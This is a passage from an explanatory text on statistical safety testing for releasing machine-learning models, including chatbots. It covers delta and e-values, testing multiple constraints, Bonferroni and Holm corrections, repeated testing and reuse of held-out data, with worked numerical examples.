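A harder problem is that the user who sets delta often isn't the person at risk. If a hiring manager sets it, a false rejection leaves the company without its new software, but job applicants suffer most of the harm from an unsafe approval. Similarly, the chatbot company's $20 million figure in the expected-loss table includes harm to users only if the company chose to count it. A company that counted only its own legal costs might put the figure at $5 million and choose a delta of 0.05. The framework applies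 whatever delta the user chooses, so the people affected, or a regulator acting for them, need a say if the choice is to reflect their interests.

### Choosing delta after seeing the results

Whoever chooses delta has to do so before seeing the test results. Suppose the company sets delta at 0.01, which gives a pass mark of 34, and the model gives 37 harmful responses. The company then decides that 0.05 is acceptable and approves the model. If it would have switched to 0.05 whenever a model failed at 0.01, its real pass mark was 38, and an unsafe model could pass more than 4% of the time. If it would have raised delta as far as necessary, it would have approved the model whatever the result.

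Lowering delta after seeing the result is also misleading. Suppose a company planned to use a delta of 0.05, and its model gives 29 harmful responses, few enough to pass at 0.001. The company would have approved the model with 38, so its procedure has the error rate of a test at 0.05, and it can't claim 99.9% confidence. It may report that a model at the limit would do this well less than once in 1,000 tests. This is a p-value, which describes the strength of the evidence, not the error rate of the procedure.

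Sometimes the company has good reason to settle the standard late, because it may not know whether to offer the model to hospitals or only to games companies until it sees how well the model does. Peter Grünwald, in *Beyond Neyman–Pearson* (2024), shows that ordinary tests can fail badly when the stakes depend on the data in this way, and that tests based on e-values don't. An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test, here that the model is unsafe, is true. Large e-values are evidence against that hypothesis, and the company approves the model if the e-value is at least 1/delta.

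One way to build an e-value is to compare a model at the 5% limit with a safe one at, say, 3%. The e-value starts at 1. Each harmful response multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.97/0.95. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × (0.97/0.95) = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. Because the responses are independent, the average of the product is at most 1 for any unsafe model.

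With 1,000 prompts and 30 harmful responses, this e-value is about 130, so the model passes at a delta of 0.01 but not at 0.001. The pass marks are stricter than before.

| Delta | Pass mark with delta fixed in advance | Pass mark with this e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 29 | 26 |

In return, the company may choose delta after looking at the data. The guarantee is now that, for any unsafe model, the average of 1/delta is at most 1, counting 1/delta as zero whenever the model fails the test. This limits expected losses. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of $200,000 from an unsafe model. For each market, it divides $200,000 by what an unsafe model would cost there. This gives a delta of 0.05 for games (a $4 million cost), 0.01 for schools ($20 million), and 0.001 for hospitals ($200 million).

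Now suppose the company runs the test first and then enters the most sensitive market for which the model qualifies. With the ordinary pass marks, a model just over the limit would cost it about $450,000 on average, more than twice what it agreed to accept. With the e-value pass marks, the average is about $63,000, but more safe models are rejected. Even in the games market, a model with a true rate of 3% fails 25% of the time instead of 6%, so a company that can fix its delta in advance should do so.

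### What industries and AI developers state

Fields differ in which half of the pair they state explicitly. Civil aviation states a numerical limit on failures. Littlewood and Strigini summarise its approach to software as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that the system meets it, certifying the system by some other, insufficient method. Some people called this summary a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini add that their own argument has since been cited by opponents to defend the practice, on the grounds that if the number can't be demonstrated, certification might as well proceed without it. Other engineers they respect would rather not use probabilities for design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both groups are making claims about which methods lead to fewer accidents, and that these are claims about probabilities.

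The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set no maximum acceptable probability of releasing a model that breaks a safety limit. They described dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards those capabilities require, mostly in words. The companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

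Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model, gave margins of error for some rates of harmless responses. A margin of error is one part of a safety test, but without a tolerance and a delta fixed beforehand, readers can't tell from it what result would have stopped the release.

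## Testing several constraints together

A model can meet a limit on its overall rate of harm and still have a serious problem in one part of its use. Suppose the company plans to launch its chatbot in ten languages, all used equally often. The model responds harmfully to 20% of Portuguese prompts but to only 2% of prompts in each of the other nine languages. Its overall rate is 3.8%, so it meets the 5% limit, and it would almost certainly pass a test on 10,000 prompts, 1,000 from each language. To protect Portuguese speakers, the company can set a separate 5% limit for each language. The company then has ten constraints and needs to know how likely it is to release a model that breaks at least one of them.

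### What the definition promises

In the general definition by Thomas and colleagues, the user gives each constraint function g_i its own delta_i. With n constraints, the procedure a must satisfy

for every i from 1 to n: Pr( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − delta_i

The words "for every i" stand outside the probability, so the definition gives n separate guarantees. If every delta_i is 0.05, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the Portuguese limit, and the same holds for each other language. The definition doesn't directly limit the chance of returning a model that breaks at least one of the ten limits. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) chooses settings that make language models run faster without losing too much accuracy, and it uses a stronger requirement, that all limits hold simultaneously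 with probability at least 1 − delta.

The two requirements can differ greatly. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and roll a 20-sided die. If it rolls a number from 1 to 10, it returns a model that breaks the limit only in the language with that number. Otherwise, it returns a safe model. Each limit is broken 5% of the time, so the procedure satisfies the definition, but it returns an unsafe model half the time.

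By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of an error in at least one of the ten languages is at most ten times 0.05, or 0.50. To get a joint guarantee of 0.05 from the definition alone, the company would have to divide that 0.05 among the languages. Statisticians call an equal split, with a delta of 0.005 for each language, the Bonferroni correction. The shares can also be unequal, as long as they add up to 0.05.

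The correction makes each test harder to pass. With the exact binomial test and 1,000 prompts per language, it lowers the maximum number of harmful responses allowed from 38 to 32. A model with a true rate of 3% in one language would then fail that language's test 31% of the time instead of 6%. If its true rate were 3% in all ten languages, it would pass all ten tests only about 2% of the time, compared with about 53% without the correction.

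### When the model must pass every test

The company can avoid this expense by using a held-out safety test and releasing the model only if it passes in all ten languages. If delta is 0.05 for each language, the probability of approving an unsafe model is at most 5%, not 50%. The proof builds on the one for a single constraint.

1. Treat the training data as given, so that the candidate θ is one fixed model. If θ meets every constraint, an unsafe approval is impossible.
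2. If θ violates one or more constraints, pick one of them and call it constraint i. This choice depends on θ but not on the safety data.
3. The company releases θ only if it passes every test, including test i. So the probability of release is no greater than the probability that θ passes test i.
4. Because θ violates constraint i, it passes test i with probability at most delta_i.

Whatever the training data, then, the probability of an unsafe approval is at most the largest of the delta_i.

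A model is released only if it passes every test, so the chances of error on the separate tests do not add up. A model that is unsafe in Portuguese has to pass the Portuguese test, and the other nine tests can only make its release less likely.

The tests don't have to be independent, because the proof never multiplies probabilities. The company could collect a single set of 1,000 responses, have the judge label each one for ten kinds of harm, and run all ten tests on those labels. The code in UMass' *Safety Test* also uses the same safety data for every constraint. It checks the constraints one at a time, each at its own delta, and rejects the candidate as soon as one upper bound is above zero. An algorithm built this way gives a stronger joint guarantee than the definition requires, without extra work.

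The deltas can differ. Suppose the company sets delta to 0.001 for dangerous medical advice and 0.05 for insults. The probability that it releases a given model is then at most 0.001 if the model breaks the medical limit, and at most 0.05 if the model breaks either limit.

However, the result holds only if the model must pass every test. If the company released any model that passed at least nine of the ten language tests, it would nearly always release the model with a 20% rate of harm in Portuguese, because that model wouldn't need to pass the Portuguese test, which it is almost sure to fail.

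### Fabric standards and p-values

Berger (1980) proposed this rule in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for buyers who inspect a sample of a product before accepting it. He thought it was too simple to be new but couldn't find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. The rule is now known as an intersection-union test. The unsafe models form a union, because breaking any one limit makes a model unsafe, and the results that lead to approval form an intersection, because a model must pass every test.

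Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. It had to withstand a pull of 50 pounds and 15,000 cycles of rubbing. Nine ordinary tests, each at the full delta, are enough, so the buyer doesn't need a statistical model of all nine measurements together. A realistic one would be very hard to write down, because some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts of samples that passed, and some are probably correlated.

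Berger also shows that under mild conditions the rule can't be loosened. The buyer is most likely to wrongly accept a product that just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. The company's equivalent is a model just over the limit in Portuguese with almost no harmful responses in any other language. It is almost certain to pass the other nine tests, so its chance of release is about its chance of passing the Portuguese test, which is close to delta. If the company used a larger delta for each language, this model's chance of release would be too high. Under stricter conditions, Berger uses a 1952 theorem by the statistician Erich Lehmann to show that the rule also keeps false rejections as low as possible among tests in which better results can never turn a pass into a fail.

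Machine-learning researchers have applied the same rule using p-values. The p-value for a constraint is the smallest delta at which the candidate would pass that constraint's test. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) prove that the largest of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for the claim that the model meets all the constraints. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also use this result. Suppose a model gives 25 harmful responses in French, 33 in German and 38 in Portuguese, each out of 1,000. The three p-values are about 0.00005, 0.006 and 0.043, so the p-value for a release in all three languages is 0.043. The model passes at a delta of 0.05 but fails at 0.01, solely because of Portuguese.

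Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on software that suggests labels for small photographs and sets aside any that look unlike its training images. They required the software to set aside at most 5% of ordinary photographs and, among the rest, to leave the correct label out of its suggestions at most 1% of the time. They used the full delta of 0.1 for both limits, with a separate correction for trying many settings of the software. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, one version of their method broke a limit 10% of the time, which is the most delta allows. The match is probably less exact than it looks, because every run reshuffled the same 10,000 photographs and used only 2,000 of them to check the limits. But it suggests that using the full delta for both limits was neither too lenient nor too strict.

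### Releasing the model wherever it passes

The errors do add up if each test controls its own release. Suppose the company launches the chatbot in every language where it passes, regardless of the results in the others. A model just over the limit in all ten languages then has ten chances to pass a test it should fail. Separate prompts for each language make the tests independent, so the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the tests were not independent, the chance could be as high as the 50% given by the union bound.

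The table compares the two rules at a delta of 0.05. It assumes that the model passes 5% of the time in each language where it is just over the limit, and always passes in the others.

| Languages in which the model is just over the limit | Chance of an unsafe release if all ten tests must pass | Chance of an unsafe release if each language is separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 3 million | 23% |
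| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |

The most dangerous candidate is one with a single flaw if the model must pass in every language before launch, but it is one that is slightly unsafe in every language if the company launches language by language.

Drug regulators make the same distinction. A clinical trial often measures several outcomes, called endpoints, such as deaths and strokes. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes a drug that has no effect but has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on each endpoint. If success on any one endpoint is enough, and the endpoints are independent, the chance of a false success is about 5% with two endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten. Other trials have "co-primary" endpoints, meaning the drug must show a benefit on all of them. FDA guidance lists this among the cases where the error rate isn't inflated or needs no statistical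 adjustment.

Whether a company that launches language by language needs a correction depends on what it wants to promise. A French speaker may only want to know how likely the company is to launch an unsafe French version, and that probability is at most 5% no matter how many other languages the company tests. A regulator who wants to avoid an unsafe launch in any language needs a joint guarantee, so the company would have to correct for all ten tests.

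The Bonferroni correction would work, but Holm's procedure, which FDA also lists, gives the same guarantee and rejects fewer safe models. The company ranks the languages from fewest harmful responses to most. It tests the first at delta/10, the second at delta/9, and so on, and stops at the first failure. With 1,000 prompts per language, the first language passes with at most 32 harmful responses, and the limit rises to 38 for the last. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the model is unsafe in k languages. When the company reaches the first of these, at least k languages remain, so it tests that language at delta/k or less. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k unsafe languages would pass at delta/k is at most delta.

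The company also has to choose its release rule before it sees the results. Suppose it announces that it will launch everywhere or nowhere, finds that the model fails in Portuguese, and launches in the other nine languages. If it would have done the same after any failure, its actual rule was to release the model language by language, and its chance of an unsafe launch could have been as high as 40%.

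### Limits on both sides

A single constraint can contain two limits. For predicting grades, Thomas and colleagues used the fairness constraint |d| ≤ ε, where d is the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors and ε is the tolerance. They split it into two constraints, d ≤ ε and d ≥ −ε, and tested each at delta/2 so that both would hold together with probability at least 1 − delta.

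This gives a valid guarantee but is stricter than necessary. An unsafe model has d either above ε or below −ε, but not both. Suppose d is above ε. The model can pass only if the upper bound on d is at most ε, which would put the bound below d itself. If the upper bound is computed with the full delta, this happens with probability at most delta. The lower bound can't raise that probability, because the model would still have to pass on the upper bound. The same argument works in reverse if d is below −ε. Each bound can therefore use the full delta, a method statisticians call two one-sided tests.

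Thomas and colleagues would be right to split delta if they wanted to publish a range that contains the true d with 95% probability, because either end of the range could be wrong and the two chances of error would add up. A safety test needs protection only at the end where the model breaks its limit, so there is no reason to split delta.

With Hoeffding's inequality and a delta of 0.05, splitting delta equally between two constraints replaces ln(20) with ln(40), so the test needs 23% more data for the same margin. With Student's t-test and a large sample, it needs about 42% more. Without the split, the Hoeffding version in the experiment with simulated job applicants would probably have needed roughly 245,000 applicants instead of 300,000.

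Two one-sided tests are standard for generic drugs. American regulators accept a generic as equivalent to the original if a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average measurements, such as the amount that reaches the blood, lies between 80% and 125%. The usual 90% interval allows a 5% chance of error at each end, so checking it is the same as running two tests at 0.05. The chance of accepting a drug that isn't equivalent is therefore at most 5%, even though the confidence level of the interval is 90%.

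Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, warn that people have wrongly treated the match between a 5% test and a 90% interval as a general rule, and that this has led to incorrect statistical practice. For example, an interval that falls entirely below the true value 10% of the time and never entirely above it is also a 90% interval. Regulators who used it could accept a drug just above the 125% limit up to 10% of the time.

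The definition and the held-out test give different guarantees when a quantity has both an upper and a lower limit. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C* requires the average squared error of a model's predictions to be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, with a delta of 0.1 for each limit. Nobody would normally want a minimum error, but the tutorial uses it to represent any constraint that conflicts with accuracy. The definition alone would allow a procedure to return a model with too much error 10% of the time and a model with too little error another 10% of the time. These add up to 20% because no model can break both limits. In a held-out test, a candidate that breaks one limit is returned only if it passes the test for that limit, so the total chance of returning a model that breaks either limit is at most 10%.

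In the tutorial's run on 1,000 made-up data points, the model's average squared error on the safety data was about 1.61 and the margin was about 0.12, so the bounds were about 1.49 and 1.73. The model passed both tests. With that margin, any result between 1.37 and 1.88 would pass. If the data were so scarce that the margin exceeded 0.375, half the distance between the limits, no model could pass. Berger makes a related point about products whose average measurement must lie between a minimum and a maximum. With a fixed amount of data, no test can accept good products with a probability close to 100%, because a product that moves further from one limit gets closer to the other.

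### Constraints that combine several estimates

Thomas and colleagues point out that a user who wants several constraints to hold jointly can encode them as one, for example by defining g as the largest of g_1 to g_n. This g is above zero exactly when the model violates at least one constraint, and its upper bound is the largest of the separate upper bounds. Each separate bound can again use the full delta, because for any given candidate the largest g_i belongs to one particular constraint, and the combined bound can be too low only if that constraint's own bound is too low. An absolute value works the same way, because |d| is the larger of d and −d.

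Sums and differences are another matter, because an error in any one of the estimates may be enough to let an unsafe model pass. UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes an interface, proposed by Stephen Giguere, that lets users type a formula for g. The software breaks the formula into a tree of simple operations, calculates a confidence interval for each unknown quantity, and works up the tree to an upper bound on g. The tutorial's example is

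g = |MSE_Male − MSE_Female| − 1

where MSE_Male and MSE_Female are the average squared errors of the model's predictions for men and for women. The model is safe if they differ by at most 1.

Suppose the safety data give an interval of 2.0 to 2.4 for men and 1.7 to 2.2 for women.

1. The difference is greatest if the men's error is at the top of its interval and the women's is at the bottom, which gives 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7. It is lowest in the opposite case, 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2. So the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.7.
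2. The absolute value of a number in that range is between 0 and 0.7.
3. Subtracting 1 gives a range of −1 to −0.3 for g.

The upper bound on g is −0.3, so the model passes.

Now suppose the true errors are 2.6 for men and 1.5 for women. The difference is 1.1, so the model is unsafe. It would pass if the men's upper bound was too low, at 2.4, and the women's lower bound was correct, at 1.45. It would also pass if the men's upper bound was correct, at 2.65, and the women's lower bound was too high, at 1.7. In both cases, the software would calculate a greatest difference of 0.95. Because either wrong bound can make the model pass, the company has to add the probabilities of the two bounds being wrong.

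The tutorial therefore requires all the intervals to be correct simultaneously. It gives the probability of this as delta, but evidently means 1 − delta. Two intervals have four ends, so a simple Bonferroni correction allows each end an error probability of delta/4. The company can instead allow each end delta/2, because only two of the four ends can cause any one unsafe approval. If the men's error is too large compared with the women's, the model can be approved only if the men's upper bound or the women's lower bound is wrong. If the women's error is too large, one of the other two bounds must be wrong. With Hoeffding's inequality and a delta of 0.05, using delta/2 rather than delta/4 reduces the data needed for a given margin by about 16%.

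Software that divides delta automatically can waste even more of it. *Variants*, the documentation for one Seldonian program, describes a simple method that halves delta at each operation that combines two items. At the final subtraction in the UMass formula, this method would assign half of delta to the number 1, which has no uncertainty, and leave only half for the two errors. The improved version assigns no delta to constants.

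The program can also optionally combine the shares of delta assigned to a quantity that appears more than once. Suppose a formula contains the same error rate in three places, and the simple method gives them delta/2, delta/4 and delta/8. All three refer to the same unknown number, so the program can calculate one interval for all of them with the combined share, 7/8 of delta. With Hoeffding's inequality and a delta of 0.05, this interval has a margin about 21% smaller than the widest of the three separate intervals.

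Often the company can avoid combining intervals. Thomas and colleagues match each man in the safety data with a woman and subtract her prediction error from his. The average of these differences is an estimate of d, so they need to bound only one quantity. If one group is larger, the method ignores the data from its extra members because they have no match. The method also works only if the user can write g in terms of averages like these. Giguere's interface can also handle formulas that can't be written this way, such as a ratio of two error rates.

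### What extra constraints cost

When a model must pass every test, adding constraints doesn't weaken the guarantee, but each one adds another chance of rejecting a safe model. If a safe model passes each of ten independent tests with probability 0.95, it passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the company would reject it about 40% of the time.

| Number of constraints | Chance of passing all, at 95% per test | Chance of passing all, at 99% per test |
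|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

These figures are for independent tests. If the company tests the same responses for ten kinds of harm, a sample that makes the model look bad on one kind may make it look bad on the others too. The failures would then overlap, and the model would pass all ten tests more often. If the model has a 95% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all ten can be anywhere from 50%, if the failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

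More data can make up for the extra constraints. Suppose the model's true rate of harm is 3% in each of the ten languages. With 1,000 prompts per language, it passes in all of them about 53% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the company would need roughly 1,700 prompts per language, or about 2,500 if it applied an unnecessary Bonferroni correction.

A safer candidate helps even more. A model with a true rate of 2% in every language passes all ten tests more than 99% of the time with the original 1,000 prompts each. One weak language can largely determine the result. If the true rate is 3% in nine languages and 4% in Portuguese, the model passes all ten tests only about 23% of the time. The company would do better to improve the model's Portuguese, or to collect extra Portuguese prompts, than to spread the same effort over all ten languages.

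The company also needs less data if it makes no delta stricter than necessary. If the largest delta is 0.05, lowering the other nine to 0.01 leaves the joint guarantee at 0.05 but makes false rejections more common. Lowering them is worthwhile only if the company wants extra protection against those nine harms.

Some combinations of constraints are impossible to satisfy. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a model to have similar average predictions for men and women and similar average errors for both. Suppose women's actual grades are 0.2 points higher than men's on average. A model that predicts the same average grade for both groups will have average errors that differ by 0.2, and reducing that difference requires an equal difference in average predictions. With a tolerance of 0.05 on each gap, a model can satisfy both constraints only if the average actual grades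 differ by at most 0.1.

Every candidate therefore violates at least one of the two constraints. With a delta of 0.05 for each, the all-must-pass test returns No Solution Found at least 95% of the time, no matter how the developer trains the model. Collecting more data would only make that result more certain.

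## Testing several models, or testing again after a failure

Delta applies to one candidate tested once. A developer who tests several candidates, or tests again after a failure, gives unsafe models more chances to pass by luck. The chances of error add up when ten models take one test each and the company can release any that passes, but not when one model must pass all ten tests.

### Picking the best of the models that pass

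Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its chatbot, tests them all on the same 1,000 prompts at a delta of 0.05, and releases the most helpful version that passes. Thomas and colleagues warn that the chance of releasing an unsafe version can then reach delta times the number of models, capped at 1. Here that product is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the tests no longer guarantee any limit on that chance.

1. Treat the training data as given, so that the N models are fixed before the company sees any safety data.
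2. The company can release an unsafe model only if at least one unsafe model passes.
3. Each unsafe model passes with probability at most delta. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them passes is at most N × delta.

If 20 models are each tested at a delta of 0.05, the upper bound on the probability that at least one unsafe model passes is 1, which guarantees nothing. The actual probability depends on how correlated the models' test results are. The table assumes that every model is just over the safety limit and passes 5% of the time.

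| Models tested | Near-copies that pass or fail together | Independent results | Results that never coincide (union bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% | 100% |

If the company tests versions of one chatbot on the same prompts, the chance of error will usually be between the percentages in the first two columns, but the company can't easily tell where. If some of the versions are safe, the chance of error also depends on whether the safe or the unsafe ones are more helpful, because the company releases the most helpful version that passes.

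Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study how a robot working with unfamiliar teammates can choose the best-performing policy from a list, among those that meet constraints such as avoiding collisions. They compute a bound for each policy on the same validation set. The formulas for these bounds include the constraint's delta but not the number of policies, so a user with ten policies who wants the guarantee to hold for the chosen one should enter a tenth of delta.

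### Trying again with fresh data

No Solution Found is a disappointing result, and the natural response is to try again. Suppose the company's model is just over the limit and passes 5% of the time. It fails, so the company collects another 1,000 prompts and repeats the test. The chance of at least one pass in k attempts is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for five attempts and 51% for 14. If the company never gives up, it will eventually approve the model. By the 14th attempt it has 14,000 labels, which together would show a rate of about 5%, but it bases its decision on the one lucky batch of 1,000.

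Repeated testing raises the chance of passing much less for models further over the limit. A model with a true rate of 6% passes about once in 800 tests, so its chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is only 1.7%.

Most developers would train a new candidate after a failure, which is better because the new one may be safe. But retrying still changes what delta means. In the earlier example with 90% of candidates unsafe, a company that runs the procedure once returns an unsafe model 4.5% of the time. If it keeps training and testing new candidates until one passes, it always returns a model, so the error rate of the whole procedure rises to the unsafe share of approved models, which is 36%.

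### Trying again with the same data

Fresh prompts and labels cost money, so the company may prefer to reuse the first 1,000. The safety data are then no longer independent of the candidate, because the developer has learned something from the earlier failure. How much this weakens the test's guarantee depends on how much the developer learned.

If the developer learns only that a candidate failed, the only possible history before each attempt is an unbroken run of failures. The training data and the developer's methods therefore determine the whole list of candidates in advance: one to test first, another to test if that one fails, and so on. The developer can approve an unsafe model only if some unsafe model on the list passes, so the probability of doing so in N attempts is at most N × delta, the same bound as for N models trained beforehand.

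If the developer also sees the number of harmful responses, the next candidate can depend on that number, so the union bound has to cover hundreds of possible next models. To keep the total error at 0.05 over two attempts, the company would have to lower the pass mark from 38 to 25. With that pass mark there are 975 possible failing counts, which makes 976 possible models including the first, and a model at the limit gives 25 or fewer harmful responses with probability just under 0.05/976. If the developer had learned only that the first model failed, a pass mark of 36 would have been enough.

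*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general rule: if everything an analyst has learned from the held-out data fits into k bits, the probability of error grows by a factor of at most 2^k, because there are at most 2^k possible histories. A developer who reads all 1,000 labels has learned up to 1,000 bits, which makes the bound useless. The danger is then the same as when safety prompts leak into the training data.

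The bound is very cautious about the middle case because it allows for a developer with a different model ready for each of 975 counts, which no real developer has. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that analysts don't deliberately use earlier results to overfit. But a company can get a guarantee without assuming this if someone else runs the test and reports only "pass" or "fail".

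### Dividing delta among the tests

If the company knows it will run at most N tests, it can use the Bonferroni correction again and run each at delta/N. This works for N models tested side by side, for N attempts on fresh data, and for N attempts on the same data if the developer learns only that the earlier candidates failed. The table shows the effect on the exact binomial test with 1,000 prompts and a total delta of 0.05.

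| Planned tests | Delta for each test | Pass mark | Chance that a model at 3% passes a given test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 38 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 36 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 34 | 80% |
| 14 | 0.0036 | 31 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 28 | 40% |

This correction requires only moderately more data, because the number of prompts needed grows slowly as delta shrinks. With Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin takes about 2.5 times as many prompts for 100 tests as for one, and 5.6 times as many for a million. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that after the correction a developer may pick any model that passes, even by comparing the models' performance on the same data, because with probability at least 1 − delta all the passing models are safe.

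N has to include every candidate that anyone tested, including the ones the company abandoned and would rather forget.

A company that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can divide delta over an open-ended series, using delta/2 for the first attempt, delta/4 for the next, and delta/2^k for attempt k. These shares never total more than delta, but they shrink quickly. With 1,000 prompts per attempt, the first five pass marks are 36, 34, 33, 31 and 30, and the tenth is 24. From the 70th attempt on, even a model with no harmful responses would fail. Shares of 6 × delta/(π²k²) also never total more than delta, and they shrink more slowly, giving a pass mark of 27 on the tenth attempt.

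### Testing in a fixed order

The company can test many models, each at the full delta, if it puts them in order without looking at the safety data, tests them one by one, and stops at the first failure. It may then release any model that passed. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses this method, which is called fixed sequence testing.

Suppose the company has ten versions of its chatbot, ordered from the one that refuses most often to the one that refuses least. On the same 1,000 prompts, the first five give 8, 17, 24, 33 and 41 harmful responses. With a pass mark of 38, the first four pass and the fifth fails, so the company stops testing and releases the fourth, which is probably the most helpful of the four. If the company had divided delta by ten, the pass mark would have been 32 and it would have had to release the third instead.

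No correction is needed because the company can release an unsafe version only if the first unsafe version in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most delta. The company tests later versions only after that one has passed, so they can't add to the probability of error. This argument doesn't apply to retrying after No Solution Found, which continues after a failure and stops at a pass.

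The guarantee holds even if the order is wrong. If the company mistakenly puts its most dangerous version first, testing will probably stop at once and the company will release nothing. When developers are unsure where in the order the safe models are, they can start at several points and divide delta by the number of starting points. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that both forms of the method perform much better than the plain division of delta.

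Two papers from 2026 apply it to language models. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* certifies policies for deciding which questions a model should answer. Across 300 overlapping calibration samples, dividing delta equally never certified a policy at the main error target, while the two best testing orders certified a policy in 23 and 22 of them. In more than 90% of the samples, even these orders left too little evidence to approve any policy, and no order certified a policy at a stricter error target of 0.5%.

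*When to Forget* (2026) tests policies for editing the context that an AI agent carries through a long task. It limits two risks to 20% each and tests each at half of the total error level. It didn't need to halve the level, because a policy has to pass both tests.

### Adding more data to the same test

If a model gives 40 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, the company may suspect that the model is safe and the sample was too small. Unlike starting again, adding another 1,000 prompts and testing all 2,000 together uses all the evidence. But an ordinary test allows for only one look at the data. A company that checks after every response, and stops as soon as the ordinary bound falls within the limit, will almost certainly approve a model barely over the limit if it keeps testing long enough.

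The e-value used earlier for choosing delta late also solves this problem. For an unsafe model, its average never rises above 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. This makes the test valid no matter when the company stops. With a delta of 0.05, the company can check after each response, approve the model as soon as the e-value reaches 20, and otherwise keep collecting prompts for as long as it likes.

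A model that gives no harmful responses passes after 144 prompts, compared with 59 in a fixed-size test that allows none. Each harmful response means the model needs about 25 more harmless ones to pass. A model with a true rate of 3% needs about 615 prompts on average and is sure to pass eventually. But this e-value is based on a guess that the true rate is 3%, and it tends to shrink for models with rates above about 3.9%. A model with a rate of 4.5% will therefore probably never pass, even though it meets the company's limit.

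The candidate has to stay the same throughout. If the company retrains it, the new model needs a separate test with its own share of delta.

### The reusable holdout

Developers often want to know how well each version of a model did, not just whether it passed, so that they can improve the next one. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that provides numerical results while protecting the held-out data. The developer can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm, which handles each request as follows.

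1. It calculates the average the developer asked for, such as a model's error rate, on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two were close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget.
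4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any one held-out data point can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that this prevents overfitting to the held-out data even when each question depends on the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the amount of held-out data, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

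Their experiment shows how much ordinary reuse can inflate reported accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no classifier could do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both data sets, built a classifier from 500 of them, and checked it on the held-out data, which gave a reported accuracy of over 63%. The analyst had gone back to the held-out data only once, but the selection step had checked 10,000 correlations on it. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within its threshold of 4 percentage points. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

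The settings in that experiment were looser than the proof requires. By the proof's formulas, answering 14 questions to within 4 percentage points at an error probability of 0.05 would take about 6.7 million held-out prompts, even with a budget of one. Fourteen pass-or-fail tests with a Hoeffding margin of 4 points need about 1,800. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in their proof aren't meant for direct use, but Feng and colleagues also complain that methods of this kind need a lot of data. A company that only needs to approve or reject a few candidates is much better off hiding the scores from its developers.

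### Updating a model that has already passed

A company that updates its model every month keeps testing after each approval, so its passes and failures can come in any order. If developers learn only whether each update passed, there is one possible first update, two possible second ones (after a pass or after a failure) and four possible third ones. For T updates there are 2^T − 1 possible models, or 1,023 for ten updates. Dividing delta equally among all of these models keeps the chance of ever approving an unacceptable update below delta, even if every test uses the same data.

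Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, developed a less wasteful method for medical software, where good test data are scarce. When an update passes, its share of delta is added to the shares of the updates that come next. A developer who expects every update to pass can assign all of delta to that sequence of outcomes. Each update is then tested at the full delta until one fails, as in fixed sequence testing. They also account for the similarity between successive versions of a model, whose test results tend to rise and fall together. In their experiments, these methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than equal division did.

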